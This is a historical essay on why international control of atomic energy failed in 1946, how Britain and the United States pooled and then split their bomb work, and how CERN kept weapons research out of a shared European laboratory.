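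Each government could conclude from this sequence that it was being asked to go first. The Americans would start by sharing knowledge they could never take back. Acheson's committee estimated that the theory needed for the negotiations might cut as much as a year from a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs and was perhaps making more. If the process then broke down, the Americans would have lost part of their lead in knowledge, and the Soviet Union would have shown an armed rival where its uranium was.

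Baruch's early survey made this worse for the Soviet side. The United States would have learned about Soviet resources without revealing anything comparable, and could then have dropped out with little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union held "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The Americans, who held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe, were asking to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to go on playing.

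The survey would also have had a military use. In the late 1940s American planners had great difficulty choosing targets for an air attack on the Soviet Union because they knew little about what was where. The survey would have produced a list of Soviet mines and atomic plants, which they lacked. A government that knew this could refuse the survey out of prudence, even if it had no intention of cheating.

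Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, since the Americans would have given up all their bombs in return for a promise. There was no obvious compromise between the two plans because the sides held different kinds of assets. Two countries with a hundred bombs each can destroy ten at a time and check the count. In 1946 the Americans had bombs and the Soviets had secrets, and nobody could agree on a rate of exchange between them.

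Each government also had reason to doubt that the other would finish the process. A writer in *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep making bombs during most of it. That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress had declared the safeguards effective. The law did not rule out an agreement, since any treaty that Congress or the Senate approved would take precedence over it. But a suspicious reader in Moscow could easily have taken the law as a sign that the Americans meant to keep what they had.

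### The vote and the race

In the autumn of 1946 a committee of scientists from the commission's member states reported that they saw no technical reason why control could not work. The Soviet member called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the available information was so limited. His objection had merit, since most of that information came from American publications and the Americans intended to disclose the rest only in stages. The Soviet Union would have had to commit itself to the plan before it could check the facts the plan relied on.

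The decisive vote took place at the end of December in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which then sent its report to the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Council, but Wu's more detailed account shows otherwise. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The findings they approved were based largely on the American proposals, but by then no longer required international ownership of mines.

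A majority was of little use, because the purpose was to bind the two countries most likely to race. International control failed the first test in this history, which is whether the rivals accepted the terms and began to act on them. The talks went on for almost three more years. In 1947 the Soviet Union voted against the commission's second report, and in May 1948 the commission declared an impasse. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly suspended the negotiations in November 1949.

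Neither country slowed its weapons programme during the talks. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor, with help from a semi-technical account of the American project. The American government had published the account in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, had supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and mark out what could be made public. He also believed, wrongly, that the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

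The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. Bush and Conant had estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years to build one, while Groves thought 20 more likely. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in the world.

### Could any plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the failure as "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. One can test this claim, at least roughly, by asking whether the plan would still have failed without each cause in turn.

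Baruch's changes to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan reduced whatever chance of agreement there was, but they don't explain the failure by themselves. Without them, the Soviet delegation would have had no new dispute over punishment and the veto, and no early survey to refuse. But it objected just as strongly to the parts that Baruch had inherited. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the consultants' plan also required foreign geologists on Soviet soil and left the American bombs until last. The Soviet delegation may have been willing to trade away in private some of what it denounced in public, but Baruch never made a softer offer that might have revealed this.

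Another explanation is that neither side was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, but they treat this as a minority view and suggest other motives, such as vanity, caution about Soviet cheating and a wish to protect private business. They agree that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost any hope it had of a deal, and that both governments were negotiating for show. The consultants, however, seem to have sincerely believed in their plan. Propaganda can explain how the two governments behaved after they stopped expecting a deal, but not why they stopped expecting one.

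The American government had its own reasons to keep the bomb. By June 1946 the army was down to about 1.4 million people, and officials saw atomic weapons as the only way to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many also expected the American lead to last a long time. Groves thought that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry, and people in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. If officials had known that the American monopoly would last only three more years, they might have valued an agreement more highly. But Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible intelligence about Soviet progress could also have led to a preventive war.

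The evidence about Stalin's aims is the strongest reason to think that no American offer would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok and other historians of Soviet policy, who describe Stalin as fully committed to building a bomb from August 1945. He opposed admitting foreign inspectors, did not seem to fear an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He saw "scientific exchange" as a way to get information from the Americans.

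Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The second remark leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had believed that the Americans would disarm. Both remarks are also an old diplomat's recollections of a ruler who rarely explained himself. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

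Many American officials thought they could stay ahead for years, and Stalin thought he could catch up. In terms of the race models, each side expected to do tolerably well by racing, so neither had much reason to accept the risks of a long transition to international control, and a better-drafted American proposal would not have changed that.

Stalin's refusal and the staging problem each seem enough to have prevented an agreement. American muddle was less clearly enough, because Stalin would still have had to accept a better American offer. But "overdetermined" is a strong claim about a single episode, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

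They list only a few things that might have changed the outcome, most of them drastic. Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating, but nobody knows who would have succeeded him or how much they would have conceded. Force was another possibility. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its atomic plants. But the American public was tired of war, and for most of the period the United States had few bombs and poor information about where to drop them. An agreement signed under such a threat would also have depended on the threat remaining credible.

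Equal strength would have eased the staging problem, because the United States and the Soviet Union could have given up similar things at the same time. In 1972, when both had large arsenals, they signed agreements limiting strategic weapons. But those agreements left the arsenals under national control. They suggest that parity helps rivals agree on restraint, not that it would have persuaded them to hand their mines and plants to an international owner.

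That leaves the approach Bohr wanted in 1944. Neither country had a bomb then, so neither would have had to disarm first. Baruch was not yet involved, and the public argument over atomic secrets had not begun. But the Americans were already far ahead, at war, and afraid of a German bomb, and the Soviet Union was getting information from the project through spies without giving anything in return. Stalin might have taken an official disclosure as a sign of good faith, or only as confirmation of what his spies had told him. Roosevelt and Churchill never made the offer, so we can't tell which from the record.

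## Pooling among allies: the wartime atomic bomb project

The United States and Britain were already building the bomb together when Bohr was urging Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union. Their project is the only case in this history in which governments pooled research on a dangerous technology at full scale, and they did it to win a race.

### Why Britain gave up its own programme

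Some physicists tried in 1939 and 1940 to keep fission results out of print, but a German chemist's assistant had already published a paper on the explosive potential of nuclear energy. Britain had the early lead in work on a bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, rather than the tons physicists had assumed. They thought the fallout would kill too indiscriminately for anyone to use such a weapon, but that Britain had to develop it in case Germany did. In the summer of 1941 the British government's MAUD committee concluded that a bomb was feasible though very expensive. Churchill then became the first national leader to approve a programme to build one.

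In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that they coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and then said only that he was considering it. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the project, counts this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the United States. British knowledge was becoming less valuable to the Americans, who had already learned much of it from British visitors. One of these visitors, Mark Oliphant, passed on the committee's findings without official authority. The American programme accelerated after Pearl Harbor, and by early 1942 it was ahead of Britain's.

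Britain also lacked the industrial capacity to build the plants during the war. By mid-1942 the minister in charge, John Anderson, was warning that Britain had to use its knowledge quickly or be outstripped. He and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, concluded that merging the two programmes offered the best chance of beating Germany.

Lee criticises Churchill with the benefit of hindsight. In the autumn of 1941 the United States was not yet at war, and even British scientists who favoured sharing knew that they could lose control of the project by doing so. A quick reply would probably have won Britain better formal terms, but the United States would still have paid for the factories and could have shut Britain out of them later.

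### The breakdown of exchange and the Quebec Agreement

In June 1942 Churchill proposed to Roosevelt that they pool all their information and share the results equally. He came away believing they had agreed, but nobody wrote the agreement down. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), this meant the Americans in charge of the project could be ignorant of the promise, or pretend to be. In December Vannevar Bush was still asking, in *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), for clear instructions on exchange with the British. By then the US Army was taking control of the project, and some American officials saw no reason to share more than they had to when their country was doing nine-tenths of the work. A memorandum of January 1943 limited exchange to the few areas where British and Canadian help would benefit the project.

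In a telegram the following month, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), Churchill complained to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that the American War Department wanted reports of British experiments while refusing any information about its own. In May he told Anderson that Roosevelt had agreed to resume the exchange, according to a summary at the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), but the dispute continued into the summer. Britain could do little except threaten to work alone, which would have hurt it far more than the United States.

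The two leaders settled the matter in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Lee reports that Churchill accepted American command of the Normandy landings in return. The agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gives two reasons for pooling: it would produce a bomb sooner, and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources needed for the war.

Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Neither would give information to third parties unless the other agreed, so each government had a veto over telling the Soviet Union. Churchill also gave up any claim to industrial or commercial benefits after the war, beyond what the American president considered fair. This was a large concession, since many people expected atomic energy to become an important source of power.

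A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Its members and their immediate advisers could exchange information on everything. Scientists could exchange information fully with others working on the same part of the research. The committee would approve separate arrangements for sharing information on the design, construction and operation of large plants, but only where these would help finish the bomb sooner. British scientists therefore had good access to research on the weapon but not to the industrial knowledge that Britain would need to make its own.

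### What each side contributed

The United States spent more than $2 billion on the project. In the summer of 1945 it employed close to 75,000 people at the uranium enrichment plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, employed almost 51,000 at their peak. The British mission at Los Alamos never had more than about 30 scientists.

Those scientists were unusually good. James Chadwick, who led them, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the neutron, and almost a third of the mission's long-term members led research groups. Frisch devised an experiment that helped determine how much enriched uranium the bomb needed, making a full test of the uranium weapon unnecessary. An official American history nevertheless described the British technical and engineering contribution as "practically nil". General Groves thanked the mission for its "great contributions" in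 August 1945, but in his 1963 memoirs he called the British merely helpful.

Lee concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb without British help, but might not have had a working weapon by August 1945. Britain's most valuable contribution may have come before the Quebec Agreement, when its scientists persuaded American colleagues that a bomb was practical. If so, Britain had already given away its strongest leverage by the time it negotiated the agreement.

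### After the German threat had gone

The project's original purpose was to get the bomb before Germany did. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, came to doubt that purpose in March 1944, when General Groves remarked over dinner that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalls this in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote four decades later, and admits he may not have the exact words. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, he explains that he stayed at Los Alamos because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he asked to leave.

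Security officers then produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the accusation was false, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

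Rotblat said that colleagues who shared his doubts most often stayed on the project because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

The Quebec Agreement had no provision for stopping if the German threat disappeared. Its stated aim was to finish the bomb as early as possible, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. By then the project employed tens of thousands of people, and the war with Japan gave it a second justification. A pool formed to beat one rival can easily keep hurrying after that rival drops out, especially when secrecy prevents the people who find out from telling others.

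### Espionage as a cost of pooling

Rotblat was innocent, but Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was also in the British mission, was a Soviet spy. The Americans accepted a British assurance that he was trustworthy and made no further inquiry. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he was one of three Britons with complete access to Columbia University's work on enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, which later became the main method used at Oak Ridge. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and stayed until June 1946. The limits on exchange between the two governments couldn't prevent this kind of leak, since a scientist has to know about the work he is doing.

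Partners in a pool depend on each other's vetting, so one partner's mistake exposes everyone's secrets. But pooling wasn't the only source of leaks. The congressional study named four people who had worked on the atomic projects and passed secrets to the Soviet Union or, in Bruno Pontecorvo's case, fled there with them. Three had worked on the British or Canadian side, and the fourth, David Greenglass, was an American soldier at Los Alamos.

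The study estimated that the four had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), the Soviet physicist Flerov says spies such as Fuchs saved one or two years at most, because Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the materials themselves. The overlap between these figures is reassuring, since an American committee had reason to overstate the damage and a Soviet physicist had reason to play it down. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

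Espionage had helped the Soviet Union catch up, and his exposure gave the United States another reason to speed up its own programme. He confessed in January 1950, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations influenced President Truman's second directive on the hydrogen bomb.

### The break of 1946 and the return to cooperation

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. It promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, unless both governments agreed to end it. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush said he was disturbed that Roosevelt had settled post-war relations without his American advisers. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of the note and had to ask the British for one.

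In November 1945, Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation". Truman and Attlee soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, describes the dispute. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up work at home during the war and was now entitled to help with its own reactors. Truman replied that he had meant to share only basic science. American officials also worried about plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They thought they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, and feared it might damage the talks there on international control.

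The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then stopped the sharing of technical information, such as how to produce bomb material, even with Britain. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had been using. According to a recent thesis that Lee discusses, the Act was less of a break with earlier policy than it appears, because it wrote into law a monopoly the United States had sought since the bomb first looked feasible.

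The United States broke the terms of the Hyde Park note when it ended most sharing without British consent. This protected the American lead and counts as defection in the sense used here. American officials could argue that the Quebec Agreement had served its purpose, which was to finish the bomb during the war, but that argument is harder to make for the Hyde Park note. The wartime division of labour had put all the large plants on American soil, so the United States could leave the pool and carry on with little loss, while Britain had to start almost from the beginning.

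Britain did have uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries divided new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the British accepted a new arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore. In return, the two countries would exchange information in nine areas, which Arneson admits was more restricted than the British wanted. The new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain also lost its right to withhold consent to use of the bomb.

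By then Britain was building its own bomb. In October 1946, after an unpleasant telephone call with his American counterpart, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that he wanted a bomb with a British flag on it, whatever it cost. The government formally decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. Lee argues that the programme was meant both to protect Britain if American support failed and to make the country a partner worth sharing with again.

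Congress relaxed the Act in 1954 for countries that had made significant advances of their own. In July 1958, the year after Britain's first hydrogen bomb test, the two governments agreed to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. The British strategy seems to have worked, but the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953, which gave the Americans another reason to want capable allies. The British and Soviet advances came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change in American policy.

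### Races inside and outside an alliance

Pooling within an alliance can remove a race between its members. During the war it did so more thoroughly than the imaginary laboratory of North and South, because Britain paused its separate programme and sent its experts to the American one. The danger it removed was probably small, because much of the danger in the race models comes from enmity, and neither ally thought the other's success would be a disaster. The main benefit was avoiding duplicate spending.

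Pooling can also speed up the race with countries outside the arrangement. Wartime pooling had no visible effect on Germany, which had abandoned its project. But in September 1944, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, Bush warned the secretary of war that an exclusive arrangement with Britain might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts to build a bomb. The *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, shows that Roosevelt and Churchill had earlier that month rejected the idea of telling the world about the project with a view to international control.

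Bush was right that the Soviets would race, but the pool itself doesn't seem to have prompted them to. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's research, reports that Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project from their spies but felt no urgency to speed up their own, even on the eve of the first American test. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the Soviet acceleration to the use of the bomb in August 1945. The pool contributed to the extent that it made the bomb ready sooner and gave Fuchs access to American secrets. On the estimates above, each effect amounts to months or a couple of years.

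Defenders of the pool can reply that without it, Britain and the United States might each have raced alone. Both feared Germany, and Churchill had approved a British programme before the two countries agreed to share one. Separate programmes would have given spies two sets of laboratories to enter, and neither government would have promised to ask the other before using the bomb. This argument is stronger for the years after 1946 than for the war. During the war, Britain could hardly have built the plants, and the Americans would have gone ahead anyway. After 1946, sharing largely stopped and Britain did build a bomb alone, though it was trying to rejoin the Americans rather than beat them.

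## Keeping weapons out of the shared laboratory: CERN

In October 1952, the month Britain tested its first atomic bomb, delegates from other European governments met in Amsterdam and chose Geneva as the site of CERN, a shared laboratory for nuclear physics. Britain followed the planning as an observer, then joined as one of the laboratory's two largest contributors. It could develop nuclear weapons and still join CERN because the founders had picked a branch of nuclear physics that governments could share without exposing or giving up any work on weapons.

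### Close to the bomb, but not too close

CERN's founders benefited from the failed negotiations over the Baruch Plan. Governments had hurriedly called in physicists to advise the United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the physicists learned to work with diplomats there. According to Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, they soon saw that they could use this skill on a problem of their own. By 1947 a new accelerator in California was producing discoveries, and no single European country seemed willing to pay for a machine that could compete. European politicians also wanted joint projects that would make European unity visible.

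Nuclear physics suited both groups because governments would spend money on it, but the prospect of atomic energy that attracted this money also made governments secretive. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, in which researchers accelerate particles and study their collisions. Kowarski, who helped plan the laboratory, explains that the field had to avoid the secrets of uranium fission but be close enough for its successes to benefit each country's own nuclear work. The founders therefore expected CERN to help national programmes, not replace them.

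A reactor would have been much harder to share, because it would have made plutonium. Isidor Rabi, an American physicist and Nobel laureate, firmly opposed including one. In June 1950, at a UNESCO meeting in Florence, he won approval for a resolution in favour of regional research centres in Europe. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities ran together. In Europe, governments would take the place of the universities.

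Brookhaven was building both an accelerator and a reactor, and many Europeans at first thought Rabi was offering both to Europe. Krige (2004) explains in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that Rabi believed a reactor would divide the members, because each would protect its national interests and its private dealings with Washington over atomic energy. Britain, for example, was then trying hard to rejoin the American programme.

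Rabi's share of the credit is disputed. Schopper (2005), a former director-general of CERN, objects in *Cern's Early History Revisited* that the Florence declaration essentially summarised earlier European efforts. Kowarski's dates support him. The French physicist Louis de Broglie had called for an international research institution in December 1949, and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi discussed high-energy physics with Rabi on the eve of Rabi's speech. But Rabi, unlike the Europeans, could give a public sign that the United States would not obstruct them.

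### What the Americans wanted

The United States never joined CERN, but its government had several reasons to want it, one of which concerned West Germany. Allied rules of 1946 had banned German research on reactors and applied nuclear physics, and in 1948 the American authorities refused to let scientists in Göttingen have even a small accelerator built. By 1950 the American government wanted West Germany to be strong and tied to its neighbours. A laboratory with accelerators and no reactor would let German physicists back into serious research while keeping them inside an organisation that did no military work. In a later reply to Schopper, Krige adds that the French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, which would have had to exclude Germany.

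American weapons research gave the United States another reason to support CERN. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months before the Florence meeting, and Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. If they did, others would have to continue the open research that American technology had often drawn on. CERN could also provide informal intelligence. A State Department panel that included Rabi noted in May 1950 that ordinary scientific discussion let American scientists discreetly judge the abilities of foreign colleagues, including Soviet ones.

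Krige shows that CERN suited these American interests, but it is harder to show how much each of them motivated Rabi. Rabi insisted to the end of his life that European unity had been one of his main aims. But if Krige is right about the hydrogen bomb, part of the American case for an open laboratory in Europe was that it would free Americans for secret work at home.

### The rules that governments accepted

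The planners asked governments for very little at first. Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, chose expert consultants himself instead of letting governments appoint them. The consultants proposed a temporary organisation that would cost no more than $250,000 and give all its plans and drawings to the member states. UNESCO invited all its European members to a founding conference in December 1951, but Eastern European countries did not respond. CERN's members were therefore Western allies and neutral states, except for communist Yugoslavia.

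Some experts wanted to build the laboratory around an existing national centre, such as Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Others wanted a new site that would belong to no country's scientists, and they prevailed, although the theorists stayed in Copenhagen for the first few years. *History of CERN, I*, the standard history by Pestre, Krige and colleagues, has a chapter on the last five months of 1951 called "The period of conflict", though Kowarski makes the planning sound fairly harmonious.

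Twelve states became members under the Convention of July 1953, which came into force in September 1954. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Foreign Office, 1960) required CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. Members agreed to help people and information move between countries, but none had to reveal anything it thought would harm its security. The Convention put no limits on what members did at home and provided for no inspectors.

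These terms avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that had troubled other agreements. Governments had no forbidden activity to look for in each other's territory, so none had to open its military sites. Publishing the results also removed most of the reason to cheat, because a member could not gain a lead from results that everyone could read.

Members paid in proportion to their national income, and none had to pay more than 25% of the basic programme's cost. In the first years France and Britain paid 23.84% each, West Germany 17.70% and Greece 0.97%. But each member had one vote in the Council, which decided most matters, including the budget, by simple majority. Seven small states that together paid less than 20% of the budget could therefore in principle outvote the other five.

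The large states had some protection. Extra programmes needed a two-thirds majority, and a member could decline to pay for one, though it then had no right to take part. A member could also leave, but not in the first seven years, which gave the laboratory time to build its first machines. Geneva was a convenient site because Switzerland paid only 3.71% of the costs, so none of the main funders could treat the laboratory as its own.

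### The attempt to add fusion

In 1958 CERN's managers tried to extend the arrangement to fusion, a field with closer military connections. Fusion, the joining of light atoms, releases the energy of a hydrogen bomb and might one day run power stations. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had worked on it in secret since the early 1950s, and that year they agreed to publish much of their civilian research. CERN's first large accelerator was two years from completion. CERN's managers feared losing the engineers who were building it, and saw fusion as a way to keep them.

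They proposed a study group with Euratom, the new atomic energy agency of six Western European countries. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) reports that CERN's British adviser, Patrick Blackett, warned that fusion went beyond basic research and might lead to trouble over patents. Member states outside Euratom vetoed the first proposal, and the British delegation wanted only an informal survey. Britain disliked European integration and limited what it shared on nuclear matters to keep others from becoming competitors, especially in uranium enrichment and weapons design.

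The group's members met, exchanged reports and tried to avoid duplicating each other's work, but they set up no joint research programme. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. Its first director, John Adams, had led the construction of CERN's large accelerator and the attempt at European cooperation on fusion.

This episode is a useful comparison with CERN's successful work on accelerators because it involved the same laboratory, most of the same countries and several of the same people. It supports Rabi's view that a field with industrial and military value would have divided the members, but it doesn't prove him right, because Euratom itself caused quarrels and a conference that September had shown that fusion power was much further off than scientists had hoped.

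### Rivals, budgets and the next machine

CERN's designers began work in 1952 with instructions to explore building the biggest accelerator in the world. Their main rivals were at Brookhaven, where physicists had just invented strong focusing, a way of arranging magnets to keep a beam of particles narrow. The Americans shared the idea, and one of its inventors, Stanley Livingston, strongly supported the European plan. With strong focusing, the designers could aim for 20 to 30 GeV (billion electronvolts, a measure of particle energy) instead of the 10 GeV the Council had set as a minimum. Brookhaven's physicists risked being beaten to discoveries, but sharing the idea did not weaken American security.

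CERN was still competing with Brookhaven in the 1960s and spent money improving its machine to keep up. The rivalry seems to have done more to justify CERN's budget than to threaten its rules. Quarrels among the members were more serious, and the worst was over a proposed 300 GeV accelerator.

*The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s* (Pestre, 1992), a preliminary history of the project, shows that it nearly failed. Most people assumed that the new machine would need a second laboratory, and nearly every member state offered a site, hoping for prestige and industrial contracts. CERN's leaders planned to choose the site last, so that no government could refuse to pay because its own site had been rejected. In December 1965 the German delegates refused to vote money even for further studies. Some French physicists asked why France should keep sacrificing its own plans to joint projects when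 Britain and Germany were opening national machines.

Late in 1967 a resolution by Germany's atomic energy advisers halted the project. In 1968 Britain refused to take part, and in January 1970 Germany rejected Adams's first attempt to revive the plan. He then suggested a cheaper machine at Geneva, and the members adopted a revised version. This also ended the contest over where to put a second laboratory.

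A member could refuse to pay for a new machine without leaving CERN or blocking the others. The governments had strengthened this principle by amending CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), with effect from January 1971. Each state now chose its programmes from a list, but had to join at least one in the basic programme. Budgets needed two-thirds of the votes cast instead of a simple majority, a concession to governments worried about costs.

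In the late 1980s Britain considered leaving CERN. Stevenson's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* attributed this to a shortage of money for British science. At Britain's urging, CERN set up an international panel, which severely criticised the laboratory's management. Turney's *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* reported that the panel did not find savings large enough to persuade Britain to stay. Britain stayed anyway. In 2026 Physics World reported that British cuts were threatening an upgrade to one of CERN's experiments.

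CERN held even though its members had real reasons to stop paying and several refused particular projects. The organisation kept working and grew from 12 members to 25 by October 2026, the figure given in tv3.lt's report on Lithuania's application to join, *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį*. CERN's record is therefore good evidence that governments can share the cost of expensive research for seventy years. Because the members faced much less temptation to cheat in secret, it is weak evidence about whether they would keep sharing after a discovery of military value.

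### The break with Russia

CERN cooperated with Soviet institutes during the Cold War. It has worked with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, since 1957, according to Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general when the war in Ukraine began. CERN made its first formal agreement with Soviet institutes in 1967. In the early 2000s, one of its detectors received parts made from more than a million brass shell casings that the Soviet navy had stored since the Second World War. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN.

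Russia was an observer at CERN and never a member. The Council suspended its observer status on 8 March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. In June the Council said it intended to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. Its statement, published by the European Physical Society as *CERN Council declares its intention to terminate cooperation agreements*, described scientific collaboration across borders as "a driver for peace" and the invasion as contrary to CERN's values. The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023, and the agreements were to end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023).

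The decision applied to institutes, so Russian citizens could stay if their employer was elsewhere. CERN's spokesman told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that it affected fewer than 500 scientists and that about 90 had moved to other laboratories. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) puts the cost to CERN and its partners at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, plus 50 million francs in equipment and other contributions that Russia had promised for upgrades.

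The Council treated Dubna differently because the institute is formally an international organisation, with 16 member countries. Meduza (2024) reports that CERN cancelled joint conferences with Dubna in March 2022, and that each side lost its observer status at the other. But in June 2024 the Council did not reach the two-thirds majority needed to end its agreement with Dubna. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the break. The CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records that the Council decided not to terminate the agreement when it expired in January 2025. CERN's agreements renew themselves for five years unless one side gives notice, so the abstentions helped to keep this one in force.

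Existing projects with Dubna continue, but the two sides can't start new ones. Tetiana Berger-Hrynova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on a CERN experiment, wants CERN to end the relationship. She points out that Russia supplies nearly 80% of Dubna's budget and 93% of its employees. Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts* describes her 2026 study, in which she argues that the institute's scientists have helped turn the town into a centre of military industry and can pass on technology they learn about abroad. Dubna's spokesman told the magazine that nobody in the institute's administration could comment. CERN's spokesman had earlier responded to similar criticism by saying that all of CERN's collaborations are peaceful.

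Both could be right, because the ban on military work applies to CERN's own work, not to what its partners do at home. That limit made the Convention acceptable to Britain and France in 1953. In 2024 it left the Council with no agreed rule for a partner whose work at CERN was peaceful but whose government was at war.

### Whether CERN slowed any race

Britain and France both developed nuclear weapons while they were members of CERN, though its admirers often present it as proof that nations can cooperate on nuclear science instead of competing. In 1954, the year CERN was founded, the British cabinet decided to build hydrogen bombs, and Britain tested one three years later. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, the year CERN's large accelerator went into operation. Raoul Dautry, who helped launch the idea of CERN, ran the French atomic energy commission that later built the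 bomb. Neither country broke the CERN Convention, which did not cover weapons made elsewhere.

CERN's founders never promised to stop anyone from building a bomb, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. They left out the contested work so that the project could exist. Because CERN did not work on the dangerous technology, it had even less power to reduce the danger than the joint laboratory of North and South, which did.

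Defenders of CERN can reply that it built trust and kept scientists in open work. Rolf Heuer, then director-general, said in a CERN statement that its commitments to basic research and publication had "ensured peaceful collaboration between scientists from all countries". An opinion article in the CERN Courier cites CERN's work with Soviet scientists from its first years. These contacts lasted through some of the worst periods of the Cold War, which is good evidence that physicists trusted one another, but not that their governments did. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed how little trust between physicists implied about trust between governments.

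The argument is stronger if it rests on the American hope for informal intelligence. Governments that can judge a rival's abilities may be less likely to race against an imaginary lead, as the United States did over missiles in the 1950s. Contacts at CERN could have helped governments make that judgment, but conversations about particle detectors reveal little about how many missiles a rival has. To support the argument, a historian would need to find a government that changed its weapons plans because of something its scientists learned at CERN.

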